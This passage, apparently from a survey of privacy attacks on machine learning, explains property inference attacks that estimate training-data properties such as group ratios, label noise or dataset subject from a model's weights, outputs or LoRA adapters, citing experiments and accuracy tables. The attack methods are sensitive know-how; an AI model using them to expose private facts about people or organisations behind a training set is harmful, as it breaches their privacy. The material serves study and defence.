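Hartmann and colleagues then tested the three explanations on neural networks with artificial data, which let them change one thing at a time. Each input was a list of four random numbers, and a small network with random weights supplied the label. The target models had the same design as that network, so in principle they could learn the relation exactly. For each experiment, they trained 1,024 target models and 2,048 shadow models, usually on 2,048 records each. They tried a white-box attack on the weights and a black-box attack on the models' answers to 1,024 random queries. To see how much the results varied, they trained each attack 100 times on random halves of the shadow models.

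To create two populations with different relations, the researchers added random noise to the weights of the labelling network and used the result as a second labelling network. The more the two networks differed, the more often the attacks identified the right one. They then held the difference fixed, stopped training at various levels of error, and found that models that fitted their data better were easier to attack.

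To test misfit, the researchers used a single labelling network and shifted the average input instead, and the attacks had to estimate the size of the shift. This time the attacks did best on the models that fitted worst, although the white-box attack lost a little accuracy on very poor ones. The researchers produced the poor fit by stopping training early, so these models could have represented the relation but had not learned it yet. The experiment is therefore an indirect test of what happens when a model has the wrong form.

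As expected, the estimates became less accurate when the researchers increased the training data from 512 records to 2,048. When the attacks only had to choose between the two most extreme shifts, the extra data made the black-box attack less accurate, but the white-box attack was right every time. This fits the point about the 66% rule, that extra data mainly hampers observers who see the model imprecisely.

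A better fit therefore increases the leak in one case and reduces it in the other, and on real data it could do either. Some results of Suri and colleagues suggest how much can leak without any difference in outcomes. They trained models to predict surgical procedures from Texas hospital records that include the patient's sex as a column. By Hartmann and colleagues' proof, changing the share of women in such data leaves the relation between inputs and labels alone. Yet the strongest attack distinguished training sets with 50% women from ones with 20% women 89.3% of the time. Misfit or finite data must have been responsible. (Suri and colleagues describe this dataset as leaking very little, which is true only of the three older attacks they tried.)

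Suri and colleagues also compared four kinds of model that predict income from census records. With shadow models of the same kind as the target, the average accuracy in inferring the share of women was 100% for linear models, 95.1% for random forests (which combine many decision trees), 82.5% for two-layer neural networks and 81.1% for three-layer ones. They think the differences may be linked to learning capacity, the range of relations a model can represent. Misfit would explain the result for linear models, but it is a less natural explanation for random forests, which can usually fit their training data closely. Linear models also vary little when trained on similar data, so a small shift caused by the ratio is easier to see.

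### How noise leaves a trace

An observer may also want to know how noisy the training data was. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* mentions one such property from earlier work on deep networks, whether a classifier was trained on noisy images. Noise in the inputs changes how the recorded inputs relate to the labels, so it leaks in the same way as a group with different outcomes.

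Suppose the true relation has slope β, but the training set records each input with a random error of variance τ². The errors spread the inputs out without changing the labels, so the fitted line is flatter:

fitted slope = β · Var(X) / (Var(X) + τ²)

where Var(X) is the variance of the true inputs. Ting (2025), in *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, works out some values for astronomical data. When the errors are a tenth as large as the spread of the inputs, the slope falls by 1%. At a third it falls by 10%, and when they are equally large it falls by half. More data doesn't help, since the line is the best available prediction from noisy inputs. Ting also trained a neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units on data with a true slope of 2. Its predictions flattened along the same curve as linear regression, and penalising large weights made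 no difference.

To recover the noise level, the observer rearranges the formula:

τ² = Var(X) · (β / fitted slope − 1)

If the true slope is 2 and the model's is 1.6, then τ² is a quarter of Var(X), so the standard deviation of the errors is half that of the clean inputs. To calculate the noise level, the observer must know both the true slope and the spread of the clean inputs. If the true slope is unknown, a slope of 1.6 could equally come from clean data with a weaker relation. The formula also holds only for a single input. Ting notes that the size of the effect depends on how many inputs there are and how they are correlated. An image has thousands of pixels that partly repeat one another, so we shouldn't expect to recover the noise level of a set of photographs from one number.

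Noise in numerical labels, by contrast, scatters the points above and below the line without tilting it, as Ting explains. It therefore affects the fitted slope only through σ² in the variance formula, so an observer with one model would learn little about the noise.

Yes-or-no labels are another case, because a wrong label can only be the opposite one. Let p be the true probability of "yes" for some input, and let a fraction q of all labels be wrong at random. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood* (2023) gives the probability of a recorded "yes" as

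(1 − 2q)·p + q

If 20% of binary labels are flipped at random, an example with probability p of being positive is labeled positive with probability 0.6p + 0.2, which lies between 0.2 and 0.8. A calibrated model, whose predicted probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, will therefore never be much more than 80% confident in either label.

To infer q from this ceiling, the observer must know some inputs whose true answer is practically certain. Researchers on label noise call these anchor points. If the observer knows none, a ceiling of 0.8 might just mean that the task is hard. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) explains that earlier work assumed anchor points exist because the error rates would not be identifiable without them.

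If "yes" and "no" labels have different error rates, the observer needs anchor points for both labels. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) proves a general formula for this case. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 on an input that is certainly "yes" and 0.3 on one that is certainly "no", the formula implies that 10% of the true "yes" labels and 30% of the true "no" labels in its training data were wrong. An input with a true probability of one half is less useful because the observer can learn only the difference between the two rates from it.

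Many neural networks are not calibrated because they are trained until they fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Label noise then no longer limits their confidence, but it does show up in their answers. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) trained an image classifier to tell animals from objects after labelling 30% of the cats as objects. On new images, the network called roughly 30% of cats objects and handled other animals almost normally, although the labels didn't identify which animals were cats. A calibrated model would have given each cat a 70% probability of being an animal and classified them all correctly, so its final answers alone would not have revealed the noise.

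The effect disappeared when Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training early or used a simpler network that could not reliably tell cats from dogs. Where it occurs, it should apply to group ratios too. In the X-ray example, a network that fitted every label would predict "over 11" for about 58% of the children with such bones, so an observer could estimate the ratio by querying it with many similar X-rays.

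### Does it matter how closely the property is related to the task?

Suri and colleagues tested whether a model leaks more about a property that is closely correlated with its task. They used four pairs of task and property from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The table shows the average accuracy of their black-box attack and an older white-box attack in distinguishing a ratio of 50% from ten other ratios between 0% and 100%.

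| Task | Property | Correlation | Black-box accuracy | White-box accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mouth open? | Wavy hair | about 0 | 62.1% | 86.1% |
| Is the person smiling? | Women | 0.14 | 85.3% | 68.4% |
| Is the person a woman? | Young people | 0.28 | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Is the mouth open? | High cheekbones | 0.42 | 76.7% | 88.6% |

Neither attack becomes steadily more accurate as the correlation rises. Suri and colleagues discuss only the black-box results and conclude that the risk is substantial whenever the correlation is not zero. They argue that without correlation, using the property would not help training. The white-box accuracy of 86.1% for wavy hair contradicts this. The better attack for each pair reaches 86.1%, 85.3%, 86.3% and 88.6%, so accuracy barely changes. The low black-box accuracy for wavy hair therefore reflects the limits of that attack, not how much information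 about the property the model contains.

A prediction reveals the group ratio α when the groups have different outcome rates at the same input. The correlation between group and outcome over the whole population is also the wrong measure of this, because it can hide those differences. Suppose the outcome rates are 0.7 in one group and 0.3 in the other for half of all inputs, and the reverse for the other half. Both groups then have an overall rate of 0.5 and the correlation is zero, but every prediction depends on α.

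A strong correlation, however, may add nothing to the leak if the model's input already reveals the property. Wavy hair, cheekbones, sex and approximate age are all visible in a photograph, so for these models the property is almost an input. Most of the leak would then come from misfit and finite data, neither of which requires any correlation with the task. This would explain the flat results, but nobody has tested it. Suri and colleagues suggest that the difference between correlation and causation may matter instead. If so, causal learning, which tries to make a model rely only on the causes of the label, might reduce the leak.

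Four pairs are too few to settle the question, especially since the tasks differ as well as the correlations. Suri and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on the X-ray data by swapping the task and the property, which leaves their correlation unchanged. When the models predicted sex and the observer inferred the age mix, the black-box attack's average accuracy rose from 94.5% to 99.8%, while the white-box attack's fell from 95.2% to 75.2%.

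## Reading the composition from the weights

In linear regression, an observer can use a formula to calculate the group ratio from the fitted slope. Nobody has such a formula for a neural network with thousands of weights, so the observer has to learn the connection from shadow models trained on data with known ratios. Suri and Evans did this with census data, giving the trainer and the observer separate records. From the observer's records, they drew random training sets of equal size at each ratio and trained 800 shadow models per ratio, each starting from different random weights. They converted the trained weights into features, trained the meta-classifier on these features, and applied it to target models trained on the trainer's records.

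To measure the accuracy, they trained 1,000 target models at each ratio and repeated the experiment ten times. A real observer has only one target model and gets one answer, which may be wrong.

The random draws matter because without them a meta-classifier can succeed by recognising particular datasets, which may be much easier than recognising a ratio. Stock, Wettlaufer and colleagues (2022) reported in *Lessons Learned*, a paper on defences, that a meta-classifier could distinguish census data with 50% women from census data with 33% women with 99.3% accuracy. By their description, however, they built one dataset for each ratio and trained 2,000 shadow models and 2,000 target models on it, so the meta-classifier only had to tell two datasets apart.

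### Why a plain list of weights works badly

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and applies a fixed function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Here is a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output. (Real neurons also add a constant, the bias, which this example leaves out.)

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight |
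|---|---|---|
| A | 2, −1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5, 3 | −2 |
| C | −1, 1.9 | 4 |

Listing the neurons in the order A, B, C gives the incoming weights 2, −1, 0.5, 3, −1, 1.9. Listing them in the order C, A, B gives −1, 1.9, 2, −1, 0.5, 3. The network computes the same function in either order, as long as each outgoing weight moves with its neuron, because the output is a sum over the three neurons. But a meta-classifier that relies on the first number in the list now receives −1 instead of 2.

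The order of the hidden neurons is random because training starts from random weights. Three neurons can be ordered in six ways. The network that Stock and colleagues used to recognise handwritten digits has 128 hidden neurons, which can be ordered in about 4 × 10²¹⁵ ways, so a few thousand shadow models cover almost none of the possible orders.

The attack can still work to some extent. In *Property Inference Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Parisot, Pejó and Spagnuelo (2021) gave plain lists of weights to a small meta-classifier. Their target models classified whether the person in a celebrity photograph had an open mouth, and the meta-classifier predicted whether at least 70% of the training images showed men. They tested nine network designs on a laptop, with 1,800 shadow models for each. The meta-classifier's accuracy was between 56% and 80%, depending on the design.

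This result is less impressive than it looks. Parisot and colleagues drew the share of men at random from above 70% for half of the models and from below 70% for the rest. Suppose the shares ranged from 0% to 100%, and an observer saw one random training image per model, answering "at least 70%" if it showed a man and "below 70%" otherwise. The observer would be right 75% of the time.

### Sorting the neurons, or summing over them

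Ganju, Wang and colleagues (2018) proposed two remedies in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations*. One is to put every model's neurons in a standard order, for example by the sum of their incoming weights. In the network above, the sums are 1 for A, 3.5 for B and 0.9 for C, so the order is always B, A, C and the list is always 0.5, 3, 2, −1, −1, 1.9.

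Sorting fails when two neurons have similar sums. Suppose another training run gives A the weights 1.9 and −1, and C the weights −1 and 2. C's sum is now larger than A's, so they swap places and the list becomes 0.5, 3, −1, 2, 1.9, −1. Four of the six numbers have changed by about 3, although no weight has changed by more than 0.1.

The other remedy is to apply the same function, φ, to each neuron's weights and add up the results:

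L = φ(A) + φ(B) + φ(C)

Let φ replace negative weights with zero. Then A gives (2, 0), B gives (0.5, 3) and C gives (0, 1.9), and the total is (2.5, 4.9) in any order. After the other training run, the total is (2.4, 5.0), so a small change in the weights now causes only a small change in the features.

Adding the raw weights would also remove the effect of order but would lose too much information. Two neurons with weights (2, −1) and (−1, 2) have the same total as two neurons that both have weights (0.5, 0.5). Applying φ before adding gives the two pairs different totals.

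In the real meta-classifier, φ is a small neural network. Each layer of the target model has its own φ, and another network, ρ, turns the layers' totals into a prediction. Training adjusts φ and ρ together, so the observer doesn't have to choose the features. Using the same φ for every neuron in a layer also leaves the meta-classifier with fewer coefficients to learn. In the digit network, each hidden neuron has 784 incoming weights and a bias. A weighted sum of the weights and biases of all the hidden neurons needs about 100,000 coefficients, while a weighted sum within φ needs 785 because φ processes one neuron at a time.

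Ganju's master's thesis, *Inferring properties of neural networks with intelligent designs* (2018), compared sorting, summing, and treating the network as a graph. Summing was the most effective.

Even summing doesn't completely solve the problem, because the incoming weights of each neuron in the second hidden layer follow the order of the neurons in the first. Reordering the first layer therefore still reorders the weights φ receives for the second. Suri and Evans also give φ the features from earlier layers. This may help φ match weights to neurons, but if φ is an ordinary network, the order may still affect its output.

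Rescaling a network's weights, without reordering its neurons, can also leave its function unchanged. If the neurons replace negative values with zero, multiplying neuron A's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves every output the same. Stock and colleagues note that Ganju and colleagues suggested such rescaling as a defence.

### What Ganju and colleagues inferred

Ganju and colleagues tried their method on census data, among other sources. According to Suri and Evans, it distinguished training sets with 38% women from ones with 65% women 97% of the time, and sets with no white people from ones with 87% white people every time. (When Suri and Evans repeated the test on women with stricter controls, the accuracy was 62%.)

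Ganju and colleagues also carried out two case studies. The first showed that a classifier that recognises smiles also reveals the relative attractiveness of the people in its training photographs. The second used a classifier that detects Bitcoin mining from performance counters, which count events inside a computer's processor. Its weights revealed whether the training logs came from machines with patches for Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that let programs read data they shouldn't be able to access. Hartmann and colleagues point out that an attacker could use such a model to find out whether an organisation's computers are vulnerable.

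The patch example shows that the property can be how the data was produced, not only a group's share of it. The property is also all-or-nothing, since the comparison is between logs from patched and unpatched machines. A company that has patched 60% of its machines would pose a harder problem.

### The test for noisy images

Ganju and colleagues also inferred whether a model was trained on noisy images, using MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. In a similar test, Stock and colleagues added random noise to every image in a copy of MNIST. They trained 2,000 shadow models on 12,000 original images and another 2,000 on 12,000 noisy ones. Their meta-classifier, which used the summing method, correctly identified whether each test model was trained on original or noisy images.

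The result is weaker evidence about noise than it seems, because the meta-classifier may have detected a change in brightness instead. The noise followed a normal distribution with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 10, so it brightened the images by much more than it varied from pixel to pixel. MNIST's pixels run from 0 (black) to 255 (white) and average about 33, so the noise roughly doubled the average brightness. Adding a constant to every pixel shifts the input to every neuron in the first layer, so the added brightness would clearly affect that layer's weights and biases.

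The alteration also lowered the models' average accuracy in recognising digits, from 94.5% with the original images to 88.3% with the noisy ones. An observer with some labelled digits might therefore have been able to tell many of the models apart by their accuracy, without looking at the weights.

The comparison was between noise on all of the images and noise on none, so it gives little evidence about whether an observer could estimate how strong the noise was or how many images had it. To find out, researchers would need to train shadow models at several noise levels, using noise with a mean of zero so that the average brightness stays the same. The meta-classifier could then estimate the noise level the same way it estimates a group ratio.

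### Convolutional networks

Ganju and colleagues' method handles only fully connected layers, but most image classifiers also have convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image instead of having a separate weight for every pixel. A filter three pixels wide and three high, with separate weights for red, green and blue, has 27 weights.

Suri and Evans extended the method by treating each filter as a neuron. They wrote out each filter's weights as one row, applied φ to each row and added up the results. Reordering the filters within a layer therefore doesn't change the sum, but each row preserves the order of the weights in its filter. That order matters because a filter that detects a bright spot above a dark one detects the reverse when turned upside down.

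This allowed them to attack networks with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, which they had trained from scratch on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Earlier white-box attacks had worked on networks with only two or three layers, or on simple recurrent ones. The bone-age models, which leaked far more, were easier to attack in this respect because Suri and Evans used an existing network, DenseNet, to extract features from the X-rays and trained only a small classifier on those features.

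### Which layers hold the information

Suri and Evans then trained meta-classifiers on only some layers of the CelebA models. The table gives the median n_leaked. This score is a poor measure of how much a model leaks, but it can still rank attacks on the same pairs of ratios.

| Layers used | Share of women | Share of old people |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.24 | about 0.07 |
| Fully connected | 0.05 | about 0.12 |
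| All | 0.32 | about 0.07 |

The convolutional layers revealed more about sex, and the fully connected layers more about age. For age, adding the convolutional layers made the attack worse. A meta-classifier given more weights has more chances to fit patterns that exist only in its shadow models.

The choice of layers matters most when the observer can train only a few shadow models. For bone age, a meta-classifier trained on 20 shadow models was right 75% of the time on average when it used only the first layer, but 54% when it used all layers. The all-layer version needed hundreds of shadow models to make up the difference.

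To find the useful layers with little computation, Suri and Evans looked for an input that activates different numbers of neurons in a given layer depending on the ratio in the training data. They then measured how well the number of active neurons separates the two groups of models. For the share of women in CelebA, the accuracy was 89.2% in the first layer and fell steadily to 63.3% in the seventh. For age, it was highest in the fifth layer, at 73.3%. The fifth layer is the last convolutional one, so this agrees only roughly with the table. The accuracies were measured on the observer's own models and are probably optimistic. On the citation network, the method selected the third layer, which was a poor choice.

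Suri and Evans suggest that the closer a property is to the raw input, the earlier the most useful layer will be. Early layers usually respond to generic patterns and later layers to more abstract ones. But Parisot and colleagues, who also inferred the sex ratio of CelebA images, found that a meta-classifier given only the fully connected layers usually did as well as one given the whole network, and sometimes better. The two experiments used different tasks, networks and meta-classifiers, any of which could explain the disagreement.

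The answer may also depend on which meta-classifier is used. Stock and colleagues used LIME, a tool that estimates which inputs a classifier relies on, and found that meta-classifiers trained for the same purpose relied on different parts of the target model. The information may therefore be present in several places.

### Training on many ratios

A meta-classifier trained only on models whose training data had 50% or 20% women can use any difference between those two groups of models. One trained to estimate ratios from 0% to 100% needs features that change steadily with the ratio. Suri and Evans found that the ratio-estimating meta-classifier was also better at choosing between two ratios, with accuracy about 4 percentage points higher for the share of women in CelebA and about 15 points higher for bone age. It could estimate ratios halfway between the ones in its training data, such as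 35%.

Suri and Evans attribute the improvement to the wider range of ratios, but the meta-classifier also trained on more shadow models. They combined the models for all the ratios, 11 for CelebA and seven for bone age, while the simpler version used models for two ratios. They do not report a comparison with the same total number of shadow models, so the improvement could come partly from the additional examples.

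Sorting models into ranges of ratios is a compromise between choosing from two ratios and estimating an exact one. *Property Inference Attacks with Fully-Connected Neural Networks* (Berthold, 2025) adapted Ganju and colleagues' meta-classifier to use up to 20 classes and found a trade-off between accuracy and the number of classes.

### Large models and their adapters

Training 800 shadow copies of a large language model is out of the question for almost anyone. But many developers don't train all the weights of such a model. They take an existing base model and adapt it by a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of additional ones, the adapter. For each weight matrix W that the developer wants to adapt, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices:

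new weights = W + B·A

(LoRA also multiplies the product by a fixed constant.) If W is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, it contains a million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 1,000 × 16 and A is 16 × 1,000, so together they contain 32,000 weights. Developers often publish the adapter on its own, and public repositories now hold hundreds of thousands of them, according to *Adapters as Data* (2026).

Adapters have their own version of the ordering problem. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product unchanged, and so does any other mixing of B's columns that A's rows undo. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) describes meta-classifiers that account for this. They predicted a celebrity's attributes from the adapter of an image generator fine-tuned on pictures of that celebrity. Because every picture in a training set showed the same person, each attribute applied to all of the pictures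 or none of them.

The size of a training set can leak as well. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (2024) introduced the task of inferring how many images someone used to fine-tune an image generator. *Learning on LoRAs* also reports success, and notes that developers may want to keep this number private. But in that experiment, the number of images equaled the number of kinds of object they showed, so the meta-classifier may have detected the variety of the images rather than their number.

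In *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, Rane (2026) tried to infer the subject area of a language model's training data. Rane fine-tuned a model with 0.8 billion weights separately on each of 18 public datasets from five areas, including medicine, code and mathematics, with two runs per dataset. To avoid the ordering problem, Rane summarised each adapter in 48 numbers that describe how large the weight changes are and how they are spread across the layers, but not their direction.

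A simple classifier then predicted the area of a dataset left out of its training data. It was right for 15 of the 36 adapters, or 42%, compared with 20% expected from guessing. This is weak evidence because the two adapters for each dataset are not independent. When Rane allowed for that, the 95% confidence interval ran from 19% to 64%, which includes the 20% expected from guessing. Classifiers that used the models' internal activations or their outputs did better, at 61% and 64%.

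The classifier was much better at recognising datasets it had already seen. Given other adapters trained on the same 18 datasets, it matched every adapter to the right dataset. It still did so after Rane added a third run for each dataset, using a new sample of the text. For 15 of the datasets, the new sample had little overlap with the original. The weights must therefore reflect features of a dataset as a whole, as well as any traces of particular records. But the datasets differ in topic, language, format and length of answers, and the experiment doesn't show which of these the classifier used.

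The attack is also sensitive to how the developer trained the adapter. Rane's classifier, trained only on adapters of rank 16, assigned all five adapters of rank 64 to medicine. An observer can read the rank from the shape of the matrices and train shadow models to match, but may not be able to see other settings, such as the number of training steps.

The choice of base model might matter less. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (2025) reports that adapters trained on the same dataset have very similar weight distributions even when their base models differ. If this holds generally, an observer could train shadow adapters on a small model to attack an adapter for a larger one. However, the finding comes from only two datasets, and the paper doesn't test such an attack.

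Research on reading weights is moving quickly. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes earlier work in which language models learned to read the raw weights of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and simulate them with up to 99% accuracy. The language models predicted what these networks compute, not what data they were trained on. *W2T* (2026), which infers what an adapter does and how well it does it, warns that such methods could eventually support large-scale profiling of other people's adapters.

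None of this work recovers a group ratio, such as 40% women rather than 50%, from the weights of a large model or its adapter. The attacks that estimate ratios for fine-tuned language models use the models' outputs instead. *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks* (2026) describes two kinds of attack. One counts how often the property appears in generated text, and the other trains shadow models and compares statistics of their outputs.

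The number of shadow models is probably the main obstacle. *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* used five or six at each of seven ratios, or about 40 in total, while Suri and Evans used 800 at each ratio for much smaller networks. A rank-16 adapter for a model with 100 matrices of the size above has 3.2 million weights, and 40 examples are far too few to learn which of them matter. The observer could summarise the weights first, as Rane did, but this may discard the small differences that a change in the ratio causes. The public adapters are numerous enough to serve as shadow models, but their developers would have to disclose the group ratios in their training data.

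## What the model's outputs reveal, and what taking part in training adds

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also query it, so the weights reveal at least as much as the best attack on the outputs. They can reveal more, because they can carry traces of the training data that hardly affect any output.

Outputs are also easier to compare than weights, because they don't depend on the order of a network's neurons. If an observer sends two networks the same X-ray, each returns a probability that the child is over 11, and the observer can compare the two numbers directly.

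### Comparing accuracy

Suri and Evans introduced two tests that use only the target's accuracy. In the loss test, the observer prepares a set of labelled test records for each candidate ratio, say one with 50% girls and one with 20%, and measures the target's accuracy on both. The observer then chooses the ratio with the higher accuracy, assuming that a model does best on data like its training data. The loss test requires no shadow models.

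This test can identify group ratios only if a change in the ratio changes which group the model handles better. Suppose a bone-age model is right for 80% of boys and 70% of girls. Its accuracy is 75% on the balanced set and 78% on the set with 20% girls, so the observer answers "20% girls". The observer gives the same answer for any model that does better on boys, whatever its training data. If every model does better on boys, the observer is right half the time. This would explain why the loss test was right only 50.1% of the time when Suri and Evans tried to distinguish census data with no white people from census data with 87% white people.

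The threshold test avoids this problem by using 50 shadow models for each ratio. The observer measures their accuracy on both test sets, keeps the set on which the two groups of shadow models differ more, and finds the accuracy cut-off that best separates the groups. If shadow models trained on balanced data average 76% on that set and the others average 74%, the cut-off might be 75%. The test would then classify a target model with 75.6% accuracy as trained on balanced data.

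On the same census comparison, the threshold test was right 92.4% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a meta-classifier that used the model's weights. In distinguishing models trained on data with 38% women from those trained on data with 65% women, the threshold test was right 62.7% of the time, about the same as the meta-classifier, while the loss test stayed at 50%.

The loss test beat the other two attacks only once, on models that detect botnets in computer networks. The property was the clustering coefficient, which measures how often two machines linked to a third are also linked to each other. The loss test distinguished low from high coefficients 63% of the time, compared with about 51% for the other two attacks. The flaw described above may not apply here, because a clustering coefficient isn't a mix of two groups.

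### Comparing every prediction

Accuracy reduces thousands of predictions to a single number. Suri and colleagues instead compare the predictions themselves, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a shadow model N and the target model M, the distance is

D(N, M) = average over queries x of Σ N(x)_c · log( N(x)_c / M(x)_c )

where N(x)_c is the probability that N gives to answer c on query x, and the sum runs over the possible answers. Identical predictions have a distance of zero. The observer draws half of the queries from each candidate distribution. They don't need to know the right answers to these queries, although they do need labelled data to train the shadow models.

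Here is the test with three X-rays and one shadow model per side. The first three columns of numbers are invented probabilities that the child is over 11.

| X-ray | Shadow model, 50% girls | Shadow model, 20% girls | Target | Distance from the 50% model | Distance from the 20% model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.0247 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.0003 | 0.0055 |
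| 3 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.0108 | 0.0019 |
| Average | | | | 0.0119 | 0.0028 |

On average, the target's predictions are closer to those of the model trained on 20% girls, so the observer answers 20%, even though the target's prediction for X-ray 2 is closer to the other model's.

With 50 shadow models per side, the observer can form 2,500 such pairs. Suri and colleagues take a vote over a random 80% of them. They attribute the strength of the test to the large number of pairs, but the pairs add no information because they only recombine the same 100 distances. Adding up the differences over all 2,500 pairs gives the same result as comparing the average distance on each side.

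A likelier explanation is that the KL test has almost nothing to learn, because it gives every query the same weight. *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko, 2020) describes an earlier attack that also uses all the probabilities, but trains a meta-classifier on a model's outputs for as many as 1,000 fixed queries. The meta-classifier must learn which outputs matter from about 100 shadow models, so it can easily fit chance patterns instead of real ones.

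### Outputs against weights

Suri and colleagues compared these attacks with the weight-reading meta-classifier on 12 combinations of task and property. The table gives the accuracy in distinguishing a ratio of 50% from one of 20% or, for the citation network, an average of 13 links per paper from an average of 10.

| Data and task | Property | Threshold test | Meta-classifier on outputs | KL test | Meta-classifier on weights |
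|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, income | Women | 50.0% | 53.4% | 89.8% | 78.6% |
| Census, income | White people | 53.2% | 52.6% | 92.4% | 74.2% |
| Texas hospitals, procedure | Women | 50.0% | 50.0% | 89.3% | 50.0% |
| Texas hospitals, procedure | White people | 50.9% | 50.0% | 86.8% | 50.0% |
| Texas hospitals, procedure | Hispanic people | 50.0% | 50.0% | 78.4% | 50.0% |
| CelebA, smile | Women | 54.4% | 57.6% | 89.6% | 57.6% |
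| CelebA, sex | Young people | 50.3% | 52.6% | 86.4% | 81.0% |
| CelebA, open mouth | High cheekbones | 50.0% | 50.0% | 84.6% | 95.8% |
| CelebA, open mouth | Wavy hair | 52.0% | 51.8% | 56.8% | 92.0% |
| X-rays, age | Girls | 90.0% | 95.4% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| X-rays, sex | Age group | 95.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% | 66.0% |
| Citation network, subject | Links per paper | 50.0% | 50.0% | 99.9% | 87.4% |

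The KL test did better than the weight reader on 10 of the 12, although it used only 50 shadow models per side and the weight reader used 800. On the Texas hospital data, the weight reader did no better than guessing for any of the three properties. The weights do contain information about who the patients were, since the KL test detected it.

Suri and colleagues offer two reasons. The weight reader takes raw weights as input, whereas the KL test compares the models' predictions. The weight reader also has far more numbers to process and has to learn which patterns among them matter. To use the weights well, a meta-classifier would in effect have to infer how the network behaves, which an observer can find out directly by running it. A low score from a weight reader is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe to release, and anyone who tests a model before releasing its weights should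 also attack its outputs.

The weight reader did better on two combinations, both involving models that detect an open mouth, and the gap was widest for wavy hair. This may be because networks represent features that barely affect their predictions. In *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*, Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) examined a network trained to predict sex from photographs of faces. Its lower layers grouped the photographs by race, and only a higher layer grouped them by sex. Hair could likewise shape the early layers of a mouth detector without much effect on its predictions. But the KL test used ordinary photographs as queries, and better-chosen ones might have revealed more.

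### How many shadow models the observer needs

The KL test works with few shadow models. The next table gives its average accuracy in distinguishing a ratio of 50% from ten other ratios between 0% and 100%, so its figures cannot be compared with those above.

| Data and property | 5 models per side | 25 | 50 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, women | 73.0% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 89.7% |
| Census, white people | 77.2% | 81.3% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
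| CelebA, women | 73.9% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| X-rays, age group | 97.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

With only five shadow models per side, the test was 73.0% accurate on the share of women in the census data, compared with the 65% that a single record would allow. With 25 per side, it matched the weight reader, which averaged 81.0% with 800. Adding more models kept improving accuracy on the share of women, but accuracy on the share of white people hardly rose after 50.

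Observers can also create shadow models in less computing time. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) replaces separate shadow models with networks made of interchangeable parts, so that each route through a network acts as a different shadow model. On census data, this cut the computing time from 12.8 hours to 0.9. The attack distinguished a 5% share of one racial group from a 15% share 84% of the time, compared with 86% when using 32 separate models for each share. An observer would have to sample about 40 records to do as well. When the task was to distinguish 30% women from 50%, both versions did little better than guessing, at 52% and 51%.

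In *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) tried making shadow models by training new models to reproduce the target's answers. In distinguishing 45% from 55% on CelebA, accuracy rose from 70% with ordinary shadow models to between 98% and 99% with these copies. The higher figure should be treated with caution because the attack needs correctly labelled examples of both ratios, and a copy reproduces whatever effect the target's own ratio had on its predictions. If the researchers copied models whose ratios they already knew, a real observer could not do the same.

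### When the model returns only a label

Many services return a label without a probability. This doesn't affect the loss and threshold tests, which need only the target's labels. For the KL test, Suri and colleagues assign a probability of 99% to the returned label and 1% to the other, because the formula doesn't work at 0% or 100%. If the observer converts the shadow models' predictions in the same way, the test amounts to checking which side's labels the target matches more often.

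In the example with three X-rays, this makes X-rays 2 and 3 useless, since the two shadow models agree on the label for each. Only X-ray 1 still tells the models apart, because their predictions for it fall on opposite sides of 50%. An observer who sees only labels therefore has to rely on borderline cases.

Suri and colleagues found a modest loss of accuracy. For the share of women, average accuracy fell from 82.5% to 77.3% on census data and from 85.3% to 77.8% on CelebA. For the age mix of the X-rays, it fell from 99.8% to 96.3%. On CelebA, the drop was largest at ratios such as 20% and 80%, and small at the extremes.

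The observer can recover some of this by querying the model with slightly altered versions of each record. If seven of ten versions get the label "over 11", the model's hidden probability for that label is probably above 50% but not close to 100%. With ten versions per record, the averages rose to 80.5% for the census data, 79.3% for CelebA and 97.1% for the X-rays.

A related idea can strengthen attacks that do have access to the probabilities. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much noise it takes to change the target model's answer to each image. They gave these amounts, along with the probabilities, to a meta-classifier that had to tell a ratio of 20% from one of 50%. Adding the noise measurements raised accuracy for all nine combinations of dataset and network design. For one common design, accuracy rose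 from 89% to 96% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, but on CelebA it reached only 60%, up from 51%.

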